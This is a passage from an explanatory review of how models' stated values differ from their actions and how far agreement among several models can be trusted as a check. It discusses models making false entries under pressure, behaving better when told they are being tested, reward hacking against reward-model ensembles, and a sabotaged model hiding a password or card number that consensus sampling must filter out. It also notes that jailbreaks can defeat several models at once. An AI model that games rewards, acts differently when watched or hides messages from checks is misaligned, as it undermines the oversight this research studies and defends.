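Differences between models' actions might come from the wording or format of the prompts, not from values. When Reblitz-Richardson left out the special markers that OLMo-3 expects around a conversation, the model seemed more cautious when acting than when judging, even without pressure. With the markers, it seemed less cautious. But moderate changes of wording often matter little. Huang and colleagues tested five versions of each prompt, and models' choices in the dilemmas varied by an average of 2.5%, compared with 9.3% for their answers to the questionnaire.

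Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When Reblitz-Richardson told OLMo-3 that some scenarios were part of an internal safety evaluation, the difference between acting and judging fell by about one percentage point in the scenarios without pressure, but there was no detectable effect on E. This is limited evidence about frontier models, which may recognise a test without being told.

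Some differences between models clearly come from safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused many more requests about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet did, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate filter to Opus. The filter blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Such a difference is weak evidence of how the two models weigh values. Kirgis could not tell whether the developers' training methods caused the differences between their models.

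When predicting behaviour, the range of situations a cause affects matters more than the cause itself. If a filter makes one model refuse requests about biology, the two models will keep acting differently there, but that gives no reason to expect a difference on bank loans. If post-training has made one model more willing to break rules under pressure, the two could act differently in any job where a rule stands in the way of a goal. A comparison of models therefore needs to separate these causes.

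### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could use Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios to compare models. For example, they could write 500 cases like Dana's and choose ten models, including two that differ only in their training seed, two with the same pretraining and different post-training, and several from different developers. Each model would give a verdict by answering "Which option should Dana choose?" It would then work as Dana in a simulated office system that records what it enters. The models would do these tasks in separate conversations so that the verdict doesn't influence the action. Each case would also have a version without pressure and a version that separates two likely reasons, such as following a rule and avoiding harm.

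Each model needs to answer many times, because models do not always repeat their own verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of scenarios, and DeepSeek did so in 86.6%. Rewording a scenario was more likely to change a model's verdict if its verdicts on that scenario already varied.

If p_A(o) and p_B(o) are the shares of answers in which models A and B choose option o, the disagreement between them on one case, after the earlier correction for sampling noise, is

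d = ½ Σ_o (p_A(o) − p_B(o))²

Researchers would calculate d once for verdicts and once for actions. Suppose both models judge that making the false entry is right 5% of the time, so d for verdicts is 0. Under pressure, A makes the false entry 10% of the time and B 60%, so d for actions is 0.5² = 0.25. Without pressure, A makes it 5% of the time and B 15%, so d is only 0.01. Nearly all of the difference in action then comes from how the models respond to pressure.

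The main result would be the average d for actions in cases where d for verdicts is close to zero. Researchers should choose these cases with half of the verdict samples and confirm them with the other half, since some models will match by chance. They could also test whether pairs of models that give more similar verdicts take more similar actions. Ten models make 45 pairs, but each model belongs to nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the models' names in the table of actions many times and recalculate the correlation each time.

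To separate the possible causes, the researchers would vary the wording, tell the models in some cases that they are being evaluated, and count refusals and blocked responses separately from choices. Adding an instruction to break the rule would show whether the test can detect a large change in behaviour.

To test the argument from reasons, researchers could use the models' stated reasons in the original cases to predict which pairs will diverge on the variants, before seeing the results. If pairs that gave different reasons diverged no more often than pairs that gave the same reasons, knowing the stated reasons would not help predict actions beyond knowing the verdicts.

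## How much does agreement among several systems guarantee?

A developer who doesn't know which of several models will do well on new inputs can run all of them and compare their answers. If the answers differ, at least one of the models needs checking. Agreement is evidence that the shared answer is right only to the extent that the models would not all have made the same mistake.

### Deep ensembles

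The simplest arrangement of this kind is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Engineers train several networks of one design on the same data, each with a different seed, and give every input to all of them. The average of the predictions is the answer, and their spread is a measure of doubt. If K members predict y_1, …, y_K and their mean is ȳ, the spread is

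s = √(Σ_k (y_k − ȳ)² / (K − 1))

Suppose five networks predict a car's drag coefficient, a measure of its air resistance. For a familiar type of car they predict 0.30, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.007. For an unusual one they predict 0.26, 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.24. The mean is still 0.30, but the standard deviation is 0.052, so an engineer would run a full simulation instead of trusting the average.

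Ensembles make use of underspecification, since their members should disagree on inputs that the training data doesn't cover. How much they disagree has to be measured. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained a five-member ensemble on 3,252 car shapes with sloping rears and tested it on other body styles. Its relative error in predicting surface pressure was about 21% for new cars with sloping rears and 28% for estate cars, a rise of 35%.

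A good warning signal would have risen by about as much as the error. To check this, Tangsali and colleagues divide the growth in spread by the growth in error. If the spread on estate cars were only 10% larger while the error was 35% larger, the ratio would be 1.10/1.35, or about 0.81, and an engineer relying on the spread would underestimate the extra error. The spread might not grow at all, because the formula doesn't compare the new car with the cars in the training data, and the members can share a mistake, as the copies of BERT did on passive sentences.

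### What independence is worth

Suppose five models each fail on 5% of new inputs. If their failures are independent, all five fail together on 0.05⁵ of inputs, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a misleading pattern in the data that all five learned from. Every model fails whenever the pattern appears, so all five fail together on at least 4% of inputs, more than 100,000 times as often. Adding more models trained on the same data would not bring the figure below 4%.

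Majority voting has the same weakness. If the five models failed independently, at least three would fail together on only about 0.12% of inputs, but with the shared cause a majority fails on at least 4%.

No realistic test could confirm the figure of 3 in 10 million. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 10 million labelled new inputs without a single joint failure. A thousand such inputs would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and any lower figure would depend on assuming that the systems fail independently. A thousand inputs would be enough to expose the 4% cause, but only if they came from a setting where that cause occurs.

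### Evidence of shared causes

Changing the seed removes some shared causes of agreement. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) compares classifiers from the same basin, a region of low loss, with classifiers from different basins. It treats two models as sharing a basin if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their parameters. Models from the same basin made the same mistakes more often. The paper also cites earlier work in which copies that started from the same pretrained parameters stayed in one basin. An ensemble of copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model may therefore be less varied than its size suggests, although McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT ended up in more than one basin.

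Kim and colleagues' 60% match between wrong answers came from one leaderboard. On a second, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so on about 74%. Plausible wrong options probably explain part of this, but an option that misleads every good model is itself a shared cause of failure. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the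 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two, so a buyer who wanted independent opinions could easily have paid for both.

They also simulated a job market in which firms rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants must have suited the job badly, and good judges would agree about them, so the result includes correct agreement as well as shared errors. It still shows that the 20 firms did not give applicants 20 independent chances.

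Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the study adjusted for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

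Kim and colleagues saw the effect in another form. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it didn't recognize right answers to questions it got wrong.

A developer can try to pick models that fail on different inputs, and Tieman and Markou's September 2026 study suggests how much this might help. They sorted the 703 pairs among their 38 models by how differently the models' text compressed. Their chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so picking the most different pairs roughly halved the shared errors beyond chance but did not eliminate them. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their answers made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

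### Reward-model ensembles

Shared mistakes do more damage when training rewards a system for exploiting them. To train a chatbot, developers often fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then adjust the chatbot to score highly on that model. The chatbot may learn to give responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to use an ensemble of reward models. If three members score a response at 9, 8 and 2, the developers can use the lowest score, or subtract the spread from the mean, so that the chatbot gains little from a fault in one member.

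Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in 2023 and found that they worked better than single reward models. Members from different pretraining runs did better than members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. This fits Chang and colleagues' later finding that models from different pretraining runs differ more in what they refuse. But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes shared a fault. If every member overrates answers written as lists, the chatbot learns to write lists, and the members' scores are too similar to reveal the problem.

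Calculating the chance that all the systems fail together, as if their failures were independent, is of little use here. If they all overrate one response in a million, a chatbot answering at random would seldom give such a response. But training a chatbot on the systems' ratings rewards it for moving towards those responses, so their rarity is weak protection.

In 2024 Ramé and colleagues averaged the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, and it reduced reward hacking in their experiments on summaries. But averaging parameters works only if the models lie in the same loss basin, and Hepburn and colleagues found that models in the same basin make the most similar mistakes. The method smooths out the quirks of individual models but should do little about faults they share.

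### Training the members to disagree

Developers can also train models to differ instead of relying on random seeds. Teney and colleagues use a penalty that pushes models to respond to different small changes in an input. Two methods from 2022, DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn) and D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues), use unlabelled inputs from the new setting for the same purpose.

DivDis trains several classifiers to label the familiar data correctly and, at the same time, to give statistically independent answers on the new inputs. It does this by penalising the mutual information between two members' answers Y₁ and Y₂:

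I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log₂ [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))]

In the training photographs, birds appear in nature and cars in cities. If the new, unlabelled photographs show birds and cars equally often in both places, two classifiers that both go by shape always agree, and the penalty is 1 bit. If one goes by shape and the other by background, their answers are independent, so they agree on half the photographs and the penalty is 0. Training therefore favours the second pair. Another term keeps each classifier's share of "bird" answers near the share in the training data, since a classifier that called everything a bird would also have a penalty of 0. The developer then obtains labels for a few photographs on which the classifiers disagree, and keeps the one that does best.

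D-BAT trains the members one after another. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that an existing model and a new one give to "bird" on an unlabelled photograph, the new model's extra loss is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that answers drawn from the two models differ. If p₁ is 0.9, the loss is 1.7 when p₂ is also 0.9 and only 0.2 when p₂ is 0.1.

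If one member of a set of M answers every new input correctly, finding it takes at most M − 1 labels, because each label on a disputed input eliminates at least one member. Neither method ensures that such a member exists. The unlabelled inputs must also separate shape from background. If birds still appear only in nature, rules based on shape and on background give the same answers, and training members to disagree can only push one towards some third, worse rule.

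When models are trained to disagree, their disagreement doesn't measure their error. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with its first on new photographs, so if the first is already right about them, the second learns to be wrong. A developer can usefully choose between the models, but their average could do worse than the first model alone.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

Another remedy is to restrict what a system may do when its models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to a program that learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, who remains available to help. The program begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts.

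At each step the program ranks the models by probability and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.2 and three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program keeps the model at 0.3, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, and drops the one at 0.1, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

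The program then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose one model gives probability 0.7 to the demonstrator answering an email and 0.3 to forwarding it, while the other gives 0.5 to each. The program answers with probability 0.5, forwards with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.2.

If the true model of the demonstrator has prior probability w, it always stays among the plausible models with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the program asks for help less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the program in charge. The second result also requires the environment to respond to an action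 the same way whoever chose it.

In a simulation, the program had about half a million possible models and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave once the choices clearly stopped matching their taste. Over 20 runs it asked for help 487 times on average, about 4% of the requests, and no client left. The theorems guarantee much less. The limit on how many times the program asks for help is proportional to α⁻³, which is 10⁴² here. The limit on the probability of an unlikely event falls only with a power of the logarithm of its original probability, so a very rare disaster could become far more likely.

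All of this assumes that the list includes the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. If every model on the list lacks the same habit, such as checking with a colleague before a large payment, the models will agree and the program will make the payment without asking.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need neither a demonstrator nor a true model. They assume that s of k generative models are safe, though nobody knows which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response y from it and calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It returns y with probability

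(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

and otherwise tries again. After R failed rounds, it returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they assign probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 to a response, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.009/0.010, or 90%. Now suppose that one model has been sabotaged and hides a password in a response. If it assigns that response a probability of 0.03 and the other two assign it 0.00003, the algorithm accepts it about 0.3% of the time.

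In any round, the chance of drawing a response y is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. Added up over any set of unsafe responses, this is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R. If two safe models each produce a hidden flaw once in a million responses and R is 10, the algorithm produces one at most once in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The guarantee holds even if nobody can define "unsafe" or spot the flaw, which matters because some hidden messages provably cannot be detected by inspection.

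The algorithm is useful only if it usually answers, which requires the safe models to be a majority and to overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each response. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, which weakens the safety guarantee to 44 times the safe models' risk. For long texts, the overlap can be close to zero, because two harmless models may word the same answer differently.

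Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but the algorithm never did. It gave no answer to 37% of prompts with one round and answered all of them with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were the same image model sampled twice, so they overlapped far more than separate models would.

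A shared cause of failure can defeat this guarantee too. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which is hard. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once, so there may be fewer than s safe models for that prompt. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a record of failed rounds to help identify models that are unsafe for a particular task, but its method still needs more safe models than unsafe ones.

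### Asking another model or asking again

Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency, can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute. The samples differ only through the random choice of tokens, so a mistake that comes from the model's parameters can recur in all of them. This makes them less independent than even models that differ only in their training seed.

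Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the answer a, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each model's parameters were the same in both modes. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. The table gives the results for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.

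| Test | C without reasoning | C with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

C also rose on all five tests for the smaller model. The AMC figures are the least reliable, because reasoning left few problems with two or more wrong answers. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting captured about the same fraction of the possible gain with and without reasoning. So the models make fewer mistakes with reasoning, but the remaining ones are harder to detect by asking again.

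Self-agreement is still a useful signal on average. With reasoning on, it ranked a problem that the smaller model got right above one that it got wrong about 92% of the time on MATH-500 and 81% of the time on the other tests. But it can fail when a model keeps repeating the same error. According to Althoubi, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's samples differ in meaning, picked out errors that one model repeated in all fifteen samples only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It picked out other errors 88% of the time. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rougher because it comes from students' separate runs with unrecorded versions of the model.

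A second model can catch a mistake that the first repeats. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model write an answer and another read it. They then measure how surprising the answer's T tokens are to the second model:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p₂(token t))

If the second model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability.

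On MMLU, the second model's surprise ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be much stronger, and the gain had no clear relation to the difference in accuracy. The advantage depends on the task, though. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions from a supplied text, its own uncertainty ranked answers correctly 89% of the time, compared with 77% for Qwen's surprise. Gorbett and Jana tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that methods needing more computation do better, including semantic entropy, which samples one model repeatedly. They show that one reading by a second model can detect errors better than one check of the first model's own confidence, but not that it is better than sampling the first model many times.

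### Is disagreement a stronger signal than agreement?

When two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that either is right. The table uses the earlier example of two models that are each right on 90 of 100 questions, with both wrong on 5 and only one right on 10. It shows how strongly agreement and disagreement count as evidence about whether one of the models is right, depending on how often their shared errors are the same wrong answer. A 10 in the middle column would mean that agreement is ten times as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong, and a 10 in the last column would mean that disagreement is ten times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right.

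| Shared errors with the same wrong answer | Agreement as evidence of being right | Disagreement as evidence of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 18 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 13 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 9 |

At 60%, the rate that Kim and colleagues found, disagreement is about four times as strong a signal as agreement. At 1%, agreement is much the stronger. The rate might be that low when two unrelated models work out a long number, since independent errors would rarely produce the same wrong result. Kalai and colleagues rely on the same intuition when they treat a response that several models could have produced as probably safe. So disagreement is not always the stronger signal.

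Disagreement is a more dependable signal than agreement, however. Its strength only halves from the top row to the bottom, while the strength of agreement falls a hundredfold. On new inputs without labels, nobody knows which row applies, and a shared cause that is rare in the familiar data could move a pair of models from the top row towards the bottom.

Disagreement is also less useful for finding errors when the second model is weak. If a 70% accurate model checks a 95% accurate one, they disagree on at least 25% of questions, and the better model is wrong in at most one in six of those cases. When a question has no single right answer, disagreement may not mean that either system is wrong. The two software-release agents disagreed when the chance of success was 70%, and neither had made a mistake.
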